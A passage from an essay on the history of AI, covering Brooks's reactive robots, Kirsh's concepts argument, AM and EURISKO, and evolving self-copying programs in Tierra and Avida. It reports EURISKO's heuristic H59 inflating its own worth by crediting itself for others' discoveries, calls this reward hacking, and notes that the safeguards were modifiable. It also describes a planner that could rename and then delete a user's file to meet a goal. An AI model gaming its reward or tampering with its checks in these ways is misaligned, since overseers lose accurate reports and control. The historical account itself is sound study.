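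The dates don't fully support this argument. By Brooks's account, a billion years passed between the first cells and photosynthesis, and nearly another billion and a half before the first fish. Much of that time went into the evolution of cell chemistry and multicellular bodies, not navigation. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of difficulty. In *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of the debate, Jordanous (2020) recounts that the computer scientist Oren Etzioni pointed to the theory of punctuated equilibria, according to which species change little for long periods and then change in bursts.

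Insects are an even harder case for the idea that reasoning comes easily to anything that can move, sense and react, because they have had 450 million years to develop it and have not. The quick evolution of humans from apes does suggest that the last step was small, but that step started from an ape's brain.

Brooks considered another explanation for the same dates, that progress sped up because evolution had come upon symbols. If so, AI researchers could start with symbols and skip insect-level intelligence. He rejected this explanation because robots that used symbols performed worse than his. But the comparison was about getting around in buildings, where fast reactions matter a lot, so it is weak evidence about which approach would be better at reasoning. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, offered a more specific explanation. Once people had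 language, they could store exact information and pass it on, and culture spreads much faster than genes do. On this account, reason could develop quickly without being simple.

### Kirsh's case for concepts

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (Kirsh, 1991) is a careful reply to Brooks's manifesto, *Intelligence without Representation*, and appeared in the same journal volume. Kirsh grants that creatures can do a surprising amount without thinking. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle doesn't need to plan ahead, because a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move, and trying a doubtful piece in the gap shows where it fails to fit. Similarly, a robot might find doors by looking for two corners in the right arrangement. This works as long as the robot stays upright and doesn't encounter a new kind of door.

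For Kirsh, someone who has the concept *red* has picked out something that stays the same across many situations and can combine it with other concepts, so that apples, paint and cars can all be red. They can also use it counterfactually, by considering what would follow if a green apple were red. A can-collecting robot that detects a red streak doesn't have the concept if the signal can only move its hand. Kirsh thinks chimpanzees have concepts but praying mantises don't. He doesn't insist on word-like symbols inside the head, since other machinery might provide the same abilities.

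Some everyday tasks clearly depend on more than what a creature can currently see. When you make tea for guests in the next room, you have to know how many there are to bring enough cups. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs, you look for someone on crutches and recognise them from further away. Kirsh also argues that perception, learning and control each need representations, but some of these three arguments are stronger than others.

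Kirsh's argument about perception starts with a robot that goes down a dead end and has to come back. On the way in it saw the front of each object, and on the way back it sees the other side, so a stored snapshot won't match and it needs a record that doesn't depend on its viewpoint. Kirsh also asks how a robot without a gigantic table of shapes and grips could grasp an unfamiliar object unless it worked out the object's shape, centre of mass and likely weight. These are good arguments for a richer kind of vision than Herbert's. But Kirsh accepts that the information used in grasping is not conceptual, and that most animals can check by smell whether they have been somewhere before. So the argument shows that perception needs some internal representation, but not that it needs concepts.

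Kirsh's argument about learning is better. A rule that closes the robot's hand on a red streak and a shiny round surface will be no use for a coffee cup. The cup shares few streaks and edges with the object the rule was written for, but at a more abstract level the two are very similar, since both are small things with sides that a hand can fit around. A system that stores only the details can't detect this similarity. Brooks's method was to test the robot on cups and add another layer if it failed, so a person did the generalising. His group failed to get robots to learn new behaviours, as Kirsh's argument would predict.

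Generalising may or may not require full concepts. Either Godfrey-Smith's shape-choosing bees have something like a concept of *larger*, or an animal can transfer what it has learned without being able to recombine ideas freely. In both cases the bee responds to a relation rather than to a particular streak or edge, an ability the can-grasping hand lacked.

Kirsh's discussion of control covers competing desires and recovery from failure. He compares a reactive robot's motives to opening a refrigerator and letting the strongest need choose, with hunger first, then thirst, then appearance. He says this breaks down when there are many desires, but a program can weigh hundreds of factors with a single formula, so the number of desires is not really the problem. The difficulty is clearer in his own example, where he would choose a voucher for a five-course lunch over a dismal breakfast. The voucher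 doesn't look or smell like food, so a creature can value it only by thinking about the later lunch.

A similar problem arises when an action fails. A radio can be silent for many reasons, so a repairman reasons about the circuit if the usual fixes don't work. A reactive robot can back up, try something simpler or give up. Its designer could add more responses, but Kirsh notes that the designer would then be using concepts to work out the answers in advance. His objection seems right for failures that nobody foresaw, which matter most for general intelligence.

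### Replies from Brooks, Müller and Etzioni

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks wrote that he had meant to ban only central models made of symbols and explicit goals, not every kind of representation. His best evidence was Maja Matarić's robot Toto, which made its own map of an office. Each landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, got its own small group of state machines, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer excited that landmark's machines. The excitation spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the distance, and when it reached the machines for Toto's current location, it indicated which way to turn. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks therefore counts plans, goals and expectations among the things this kind of robot had demonstrated.

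Toto shows that layered robots can deal with more than what is in front of them, but it doesn't refute Kirsh's main point. The machines for a corridor could help Toto reach the corridor, but Toto could not use them to work out whether a table would fit through it or what would happen if someone locked the door. Brooks expected thought to emerge without special programming as robots coped with more complex surroundings. He presented this as a feeling, and Toto gives it no particular support.

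The philosopher Vincent Müller thinks both sides were wrong to focus on representation. In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (2007), he points out that when a traditional program stores a symbol labelled "chair", the label means something only to the programmer. In that sense, traditional AI had no more representation than Brooks's robots did. The robots differed in having no central controller, and Müller sees no proof that intelligence requires one, although he thinks consciousness probably does.

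This is a fair point against Brooks's slogans, but it does not refute Kirsh's argument, because we can test whether a system recombines what it knows without first settling whether its symbols mean anything to it. Müller also cites a textbook's list of practical problems with the approach: the robots fail when they have to combine sensor readings over time in complicated ways, they are hard to give new tasks, and nobody can easily follow what a large collection of interacting machines is doing. The difficulty with new tasks is probably the most serious for anyone hoping for generality.

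Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He argues that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them are cheap. He and two colleagues built a software robot, or "softbot", named Rodney, which worked by typing commands into the UNIX operating system.

*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes how Rodney differed from one of Brooks's creatures. A user could give Rodney a new goal, such as compressing every large file that nobody had changed for a week, and Rodney would search for a sequence of commands that achieved it. If a command failed, Rodney went back and tried another. It could therefore take on jobs that nobody had written a routine for, as long as its commands covered them.

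Explicit goals caused problems too. A planner asked to find a file named "core-dump" could satisfy the request by renaming somebody's research paper "core-dump", and if the next step was to delete the file, the paper would be gone. Etzioni and colleagues therefore had to mark some goals as facts the planner should find out without changing. They had also written descriptions of more than 40 UNIX commands by hand. Rodney could recombine its knowledge in a way that Herbert could not, but it depended just as heavily on its programmers for that knowledge.

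### What happened afterwards

The robots led to useful products. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded in 1990, launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early models had no map. They spiralled, followed walls and bounced off furniture until they had probably covered the floor, and they sold in the millions. In 2015 the company introduced a model that used a camera to build a map, because a cleaner that keeps track of where it has been wastes less time. According to Jordanous, NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers also used behaviour-based principles, while the earlier Pathfinder mission combined layers like Brooks's with a more traditional program above them.

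Combinations like this became normal, although Brooks had predicted that putting a planner on top of reactive layers would only postpone the planner's problems. In 2007, Müller reported that commercial robots typically used a reactive bottom layer with something else above it. Brooks's own group began work in 1993 on Cog, a robot with a human-like head and arms, rather than progressing gradually from artificial insects to reptiles and mammals.

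Broad abstract skill eventually came from language models, which learned from enormous amounts of text, with no insect-like layer beneath them, and now write software and prove theorems. This refutes Brooks's order of development, at least as a requirement. He held that without taking part in the world and perceiving it, an agent has no meaning to work with, only "random symbols". One could defend him by saying that the models got their grounding from the people who wrote the text, who had bodies. That may well be true, but then his practical advice no longer holds, because a machine can skip the insect stage if it has access to the writing of creatures that went through it.

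His ranking of what is hard has held up much better. Language models could write working programs before robots could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, which is roughly what one would expect if moving and sensing are harder than reasoning. But some of the gap could reflect a shortage of training data, since the internet holds far more text than recordings of hands at work.

Kirsh's argument also holds up fairly well, though not because anyone wrote concepts into a machine as symbols. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of weights, yet it can combine familiar ideas in new ways and answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Kirsh left open the possibility of such a system, with the abilities of a concept user but different machinery. Brooks's suspicion of hand-written models of the world also proved largely right, since they turned out to be a dead end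 for broad intelligence.

Nobody has refuted or really tested Brooks's prediction that thought would emerge from enough layers. His robot Genghis needed 57 state machines to walk, and each further ability added machines, wires and ways for them to interfere, all of which a person had to work out. To find out what a million machines would do, Brooks would have needed a program that could write the layers itself.

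## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University created EURISKO, a program that wrote new rules for itself and had some rules about how to write rules. It was already running when Brooks built his first reactive robot.

Earlier programs had changed much less about themselves. The best known was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. As Samuel explains in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by multiplying features of the board, such as freedom to move, by weights and adding up the results. After each move, it compared its earlier score with the one it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, it shifted weight towards the features that had raised it. The program used 16 features at a time and replaced the least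 useful from a reserve of 22. After 28 games, people described it as a better-than-average player.

Samuel had written all 38 features and the procedure for adjusting their weights himself. He had also fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed the sign of that rule, the program would have got better at losing its pieces. He wanted the program to invent its own features but had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. Samuel's follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports much stronger play with better methods, though still not strong enough to beat masters.

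### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

Lenat's first attempt at a program that invents things was AM, his 1976 doctoral project. It started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory (the mathematics of collections), and looked for interesting new ones rather than trying to solve a particular problem.

AM stored each concept as a frame, a kind of form with about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, suggested how to fill the slots and when to create a new concept. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls such rules "compiled hindsight". The heuristics also added tasks to a list called the agenda, with reasons for each one. AM used these reasons to score each task and always worked on the one with the highest score.

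Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, gives enough of the record to follow one discovery from start to finish:

1. AM tested random pairs of sets to see whether they were equal, and very few were. One heuristic recommended generalising any concept with very few examples. A looser version of equality was "has the same length as", which led to the natural numbers.
2. Multiplication followed. Another heuristic recommended studying the inverse of an interesting function, and running multiplication backwards gives a number's divisors.
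3. AM worked out the divisors of 26 numbers. A heuristic about extreme cases then led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three.
4. All 11 numbers with three divisors were perfect squares, such as 49. AM took their square roots and found that each root had exactly two divisors. It raised the worth of both concepts, and the person at the keyboard renamed "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

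The pattern is real, because a number has exactly three divisors only if it is the square of a prime p, and those divisors are 1, p and p². AM had no way to prove this or anything else. But within a couple of hours it had defined about 300 concepts, around half of them well known to mathematicians. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

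The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of AM's concepts that were good then dropped from 62.5% to under 10%. AM defined numbers that were both odd and even, for example. Lenat thought this happened because AM's heuristics suited sets, but it was now working on numbers and had no way to write new heuristics for them.

### How heuristics edited other heuristics

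Lenat solved this in EURISKO by storing each heuristic as a frame too. A rule such as "if an operator has been used many times successfully, it's worth trying to generalize it" could now apply to a heuristic as well as to multiplication.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes what happened when this rule picked out a heuristic called H12. Every heuristic had a quick test of whether it might be relevant and a slower test of whether it really was. H12's quick test joined several conditions with AND, and the program made a copy of H12 that used OR instead. This is like changing "numbers that are large and even" to "numbers that are large or even". The copy passed the quick test much more often than H12 but passed the slow test no more often, so the change gained nothing.

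EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The first and a variant of the second became permanent. This changed the improver itself, because it affected how EURISKO made later changes, but EURISKO had learned only to avoid one kind of bad edit.

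Larger changes failed. Lenat had stored EURISKO's main control loop as editable frames so that the program could improve it, but he reports that this "always resulted in bugs". EURISKO had slightly more success with smaller pieces of code. Lisp, the language Lenat used, has a fast equality test called EQ and a slower, more thorough one called EQUAL. EURISKO came up with the rule that using EQ instead of EQUAL saves time when the faster test is sufficient, and applied the rule to its own code. Most of the replacements introduced errors, but a few were improvements.

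### The Traveller contests of 1981 and 1982

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which allowed around 10⁵⁰ different ships. Fighting the battles took little skill, so a computer could evaluate a fleet fairly well by simulating them.

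Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game's rules and a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO changed the fleet at random, simulated a battle, and compared the winner with the loser to extract a rule of thumb, such as "more armor is better". These rules of thumb then guided later changes. According to Johnson, EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles in total.

The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most human entrants brought about 20 big ships, much like the fleet EURISKO had started from. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left 81 of EURISKO's ships against 15 of the opponent's, the second left 70 against 11, and the fourth left 46 against 1. EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before.

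Some of EURISKO's best ideas came from accidents and loopholes. In one simulation, a tiny, very agile lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it. EURISKO made such a ship a standard part of the fleet, then designed another to destroy any that an opponent might bring. In the final, Lenat pointed out that the tiny ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary, and the opponent surrendered. EURISKO also exploited the rule that a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

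The organisers banned repairs and made other changes for 1982. Many of EURISKO's designs became useless, but its more general rules of thumb still worked, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones. It won again, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armour. Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

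The second victory is better evidence of learning than the first, because the new rules worked as a rough held-out test. But others also recognised the weakness of big ships. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet. Early the next year, Doug Housman wrote in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) that "Rocks" had won that year's tournaments and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. EURISKO's 75 main ships were such rocks, armoured planetoids with missiles, according to the fleet list that collins355 posted in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*.

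Lenat also did much of the work. Every morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. He said the program had produced all the innovative designs, but that neither could have won alone. To find out how much self-modification contributed, he would have had to run the same search with EURISKO's heuristics frozen and without his morning edits.

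### Which change deserves the credit?

Self-modifying programs face a similar problem internally, because a success may come long after the change that made it possible. Samuel's checkers program had this difficulty with ordinary moves. It credited the position just before a spectacular capture, although an earlier, quieter move had set the capture up. When Samuel made the program compare positions that were further apart, it sometimes credited a position that was too early.

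When a program edits its heuristics, more steps separate a change from its result. Suppose heuristic A writes heuristic B, and B suggests a ship that wins a battle. The win might be due to A, to B, to the rest of the fleet or to luck. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because a heuristic might have to produce a dozen concepts before anyone could judge it.

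EURISKO sometimes learned a good lesson for the wrong reason. Every concept had a worth from 0 to 1,000, and the worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as ships that carried them kept losing. These ships lost mainly because opponents could buy enough armour to make the guns harmless. But EURISKO attributed the losses to the guns' inability to hit at long range, and concluded that a fleet shouldn't have many weapons that can't hit at certain ranges. Lenat thought this was sensible advice anyway.

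A more serious failure came from a heuristic called H59, whose worth climbed to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited until he worked out that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth. The scoring system was rewarding it for other heuristics' discoveries, though it had found nothing itself. This is an early case of reward hacking, which researchers now also see in coding agents.

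Ordinary safeguards could not solve the problem, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed the safeguards too. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. EURISKO also once produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

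### Why small changes stopped working

When Lenat first let heuristics edit each other, the results were repeatedly terrible. This made him reconsider why AM had worked. Its success had to do with the language in which it stored its ideas. Lenat and John Seely Brown discuss this further in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984).

AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code. The code for "set of sets" checked that something was a set and that every member was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it got "list of lists", another meaningful concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas can be written as short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produces another. AM was really searching through small Lisp programs, and Lenat admits that this description makes its success look more like a fluke. He also gives AM little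 credit for finding arithmetic, because he had supplied it with "bags", collections that can contain the same item twice and are a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

The advantage disappeared as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, because a one-word change to a long program usually breaks it. Heuristics were harder to change usefully from the start, because many had conditions or actions longer than a page of code, and Lisp has no special connection with rules of thumb.

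To remedy this, Lenat broke each heuristic into many small slots with narrow purposes. For example, many heuristics ended by printing something, so he created a slot just for final printing. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics again. But the language needed about one new type of slot for every seven new heuristics. EURISKO could add slots itself, but Lenat had designed much of the language. In 500 hours of running on mathematics, EURISKO produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

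This explanation fits the failures well and accounts for why EURISKO could improve small, labelled pieces of code but not its own control loop. However, Lenat acknowledges that his more detailed criteria for a suitable subject are circular, since he derived them from the successes and failures they are supposed to explain.

Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's program to illustrate the wider problem in AI research of impressive programs whose techniques remain obscure. Lenat accepted part of the criticism. The 243 heuristics in his thesis, for instance, corresponded to only about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large, so a reader can't tell from a one-sentence heuristic how much of the cleverness lies in the code behind it.

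The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain it. Ken Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gave Lenat more credit for trying to diagnose the trouble, noting that most AI researchers moved on after a few good examples. But Haase agreed that AM had not fulfilled its promise, as no generation of "automated super-mathematicians" had appeared.

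### From EURISKO to Cyc

Lenat came to think the deeper problem was a lack of background knowledge. He had already made part of this argument about AM in 1979. AM never discovered many basic ideas, such as proof, and the few it did find came without powerful heuristics for using them. Lenat thought a programmer could usually supply a concept in a couple of hours, while the program would waste far more time trying to master it alone.

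This weakness hadn't shown in Traveller, because the rulebooks contained everything that mattered in the game. Lenat even thought that EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped, since it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. In most other subjects, a program needs to know many things that no rulebook mentions, such as that people can't be in two places at once.

In 1984 Lenat began the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, to write down this kind of knowledge by hand. He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. The project became a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and Lenat led it until his death in 2023. By 2017 Cyc contained about 24.5 million facts and rules, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years to produce. Companies and government agencies used it for specialised work, but it never became able to learn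 the rest on its own. Language models later acquired much of the same everyday knowledge by training on text.

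## Tierra and Avida, self-copying programs that evolve

EURISKO depended on Lenat to read its results every morning and delete its bad ideas. Evolution turned simple self-copying molecules into human minds without this kind of supervision. Perhaps it could do something similar with programs that copy themselves with occasional mistakes and compete for computer memory. Nobody would have to write heuristics or choose which changes to keep, because survival would be the evaluation signal.

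*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) sets out this argument in steps. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it can't be extremely hard for an evolutionary process. Computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution. Evolving programs should then reach human-level intelligence too.

The first inference is weaker than it looks, because we can't tell from our existence alone whether we were lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every species able to ask the question would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom think the timing of events in the history of life, and abilities that evolved several times independently, rule out many, but not all, of the pessimistic possibilities.

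The step about computers assumes enough generations, a large enough population, and an environment where being cleverer helps creatures survive and reproduce. In nature it often doesn't, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature.

### How Tierra worked

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built the best-known early test. As Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, he wanted to study how life diversified rather than how it began, so he wrote the first self-copying program himself. His system, Tierra, worked as follows:

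1. Ray put one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, into a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions.
2. The ancestor found its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It then reserved a free block of that length, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy to run on its own.
3. Tierra gave each program a short slice of processor time in turn.
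4. Once the programs filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them. It generally took the oldest first, but programs that made errors moved up the queue.
5. Tierra flipped about one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and a few more elsewhere in memory.

Programs in Tierra left more descendants if they copied themselves quickly and reliably, and the system had no other measure of success. Each program contained its own copying routine, so mutations could also change how it reproduced.

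Lenat had found that a one-word change to a long program usually breaks it, and ordinary machine code has the same problem. Ray therefore designed a language in which small changes were less likely to break a program. It had only 32 instructions, and a jump went to the nearest matching pattern rather than to a numbered address, so the jump could still work after the code around it had moved.

### How one flipped bit made a parasite

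The ancestor's copying routine began with the marker 1100, and the whole program ended with 1110. A single bit flip can turn 1100 into 1110. A program with this mutation finds the end marker at the start of its copying routine, so it measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, leaving its offspring without a copying routine.

The short program can still reproduce, because Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When the short program searches for 1100, it finds the marker in a neighbour and uses the neighbour's routine to copy itself. It has less to copy, so it multiplies faster than its host. But if hosts become scarce, most of these parasites find no routine within reach and die off, and the hosts recover.

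Ray had not planned these parasites or the adaptations that followed. Programs of 79 instructions evolved that resisted the parasites, and later a parasite of 51 instructions got around the resistance. Other programs became "hyper-parasites". When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite then used its processor time to make hyper-parasites.

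However, all these inventions concerned copying, and the programs never became good at anything else. In long runs, the length of most programs stayed close to 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800 and remained there. The longer programs may not have been more complex. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* estimates the complexity of some of Tierra's programs, and none of those it lists scored higher than the ancestor. The ancestor scored about 70, while a 397-instruction program scored only 34.

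### Avida and the nine logic functions

In Avida, a later system, programs copied themselves and could also earn extra processor time by reading numbers and performing logic on them. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to find out how evolution produces an ability that requires many coordinated instructions.

The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which compares two strings of bits and outputs 1 wherever they match. For 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. The only logic instruction in Avida's language was NAND, which outputs 0 where both bits are 1, and outputs 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the results around, and the shortest version the researchers could write had 19 instructions. A program got credit only if all 32 bits of its answer were right.

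Each logic function a program performed multiplied its supply of processor time. NOT and NAND each doubled it, two other functions multiplied it by 4, two by 8 and two by 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Every population started as 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but perform no logic functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
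|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the other eight | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more variants, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. Without a reward for the simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts that EQU could be built from. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced in most detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. However, no single simpler function was essential, because EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two functions went unrewarded.

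### Why some harmful mutations were necessary

In that lineage, the 110th change destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the resulting code. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, which showed that EQU depended on it.

The lineage recovered because the reward for EQU outweighed the rewards it lost. Losing NAND halved the program's reward. The mutation that produced EQU multiplied the reward by 32 but also destroyed the AND function, which had been worth a factor of 4. Counting only these rewards, the program ended up with four times as much processor time as it had two steps earlier. In five of the 23 successful populations, the change just before EQU was harmful, and in three of these EQU did not work without that change.

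Avida let the weakened program survive long enough to reproduce, but a search that kept only the best version so far would have discarded it. This is a good argument for open-ended search, which keeps varied earlier versions as starting points even if they score worse. Some coding agents now keep an archive of their own past versions for the same reason.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a fair answer for biology, but less encouraging for anyone hoping that programs will become intelligent by themselves, because people chose the functions and set the rewards. A program that could perform all nine functions got over 33 million times the processor time of an equally long one that could perform none, and no further rewards were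 available.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski both began with a program that a person had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. They used a tiny language, BFF, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result as one program, and cut it in half again, without scoring any of the programs. Since the instructions could change any byte in the pair, programs often rewrote themselves and each other.

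Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. To check whether such programs had been there from the start, the researchers stopped other runs after 128 rounds and found a takeover in only 3 of 1,000. When they planted one hand-written copier, it took over in 22% of runs of that length. Takeovers also happened in about half of the long runs without random mutations. They concluded that self-copying programs arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other.

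Some of the same researchers have since revised this explanation. In 2024 they could detect copiers only after a takeover, but in *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that could detect individual copiers. The original system went through about 5 million programs, on average, before the first copier appeared. Drawing programs at random took 29 million if the bytes were completely random, but only 450,000 if half the bytes were instructions. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, although a copier needs it to spread.

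Whether copiers emerge depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no copiers after billions of executions. The shortest copier they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in an easier variant of the language, and random code is very unlikely to contain a working copier that long.

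In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues combined this approach with tasks. They started with random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real processor. Programs that correctly evaluated a polynomial (a formula such as x² + 3x) got more chances to interact. The first copiers needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as these copiers spread. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic. A control version with copying built in still solved more of the harder tasks, so having to evolve self-copying hindered problem-solving.

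### Why complexity levels off

The most common explanation is that programs quickly exhaust the opportunities in a simple environment. Once a Tierran program copies itself well, extra instructions mostly slow it down unless they help it exploit its neighbours. Avida and Tierra also stop programs from overwriting each other. This protects the programs, but *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) points out that it also limits how they can interact.

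Copying errors also limit how long programs can grow. At one error per 1,000 instructions, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly about 92% of the time, but a 1,000-instruction program does so only about 37% of the time. Ray saw two populations die out shortly after their programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, and he suspected that the mutation rate was too high for programs of that length.

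Researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new forms instead of settling down, but they have not agreed on an exact definition. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) formally requires that for every time t, there is a later time at which the system is more complex. This is too easy to satisfy, since a program that just counts upwards forever will produce numbers of ever greater complexity. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) requires instead that a learner can keep acquiring useful information about its environment. Avida's logic tasks do not meet this requirement, because a program that performs all nine has nothing left to learn from them.

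Measuring open-endedness is difficult too. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists several approaches, including statistics of evolutionary activity and measures based on data compression, and notes that most artificial systems reach a plateau. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a compression measure that subtracts the compressed size per byte from the average information per byte, calculated from how often each value occurs. Random bytes score 8 − 8 = 0 because they don't compress. Thousands of copies of one program with 64 different bytes score almost 6, since each byte carries 6 bits but the copies compress to almost nothing. The measure is good at detecting a takeover, but a high score doesn't mean the programs can do anything besides copy themselves.

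Variety can also increase when complexity does not. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) studied patterns of coloured cells that compete and copy themselves on a grid. On small grids, the average pattern stayed at two or three cells, yet the number of different patterns kept rising. Whether the system had stopped developing therefore depends on whether we measure novelty or size.

### Are the worlds just too small?

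These worlds are tiny compared with life on Earth. One Avida population produced roughly 57 million programs (3,600 × 16,000). Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. The lower figure must be too low if it includes bacteria, since about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today. Yet even the lower figure is more than 10²² times the size of the Avida population. Cicala and colleagues ran half a million programs for a million rounds, which still falls short of the lower figure by a factor of about 10¹⁸.

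Most of those creatures had no brain, so Shulman and Bostrom also counted neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of this in one year would be equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons in real time. At 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, that takes 10³⁷ operations per second. A data centre with a million AI chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would provide roughly 10²¹. A well-designed search could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

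Experiments suggest that a larger population alone does little good. Cicala and colleagues gave each of 32 polynomials its own isolated population of 524,288 programs, and these populations solved at most the 15 simplest tasks. They then divided a single population of that size among all 32 tasks and let 5% of interactions cross between groups. Each task now had a 32nd of the programs, but the system solved many more tasks, including quadratic and cubic polynomials, because programs that had solved easy tasks could spread to harder ones. Without any crossing, the small groups solved nothing beyond linear polynomials.

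Horiguchi and Sayama's results changed dramatically on grids more than about 300 cells wide, where a single structure often grew until it covered about 65% of the space. Its advantage came mainly from its size, because the simulation chose competitors by picking cells at random, which gave large structures more chances to copy themselves.

All of these experiments are far smaller than life on Earth, so they can't rule out that something new would happen at that scale, but they make it unlikely that size is the main obstacle at present. On Earth, living things kept creating new problems and opportunities for each other, as Tierra's parasites did briefly. A larger memory gives programs more space to evolve in, but it does not by itself create selection for anything except better copying.

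## The Gödel machine and the theory of when a self-change is justified

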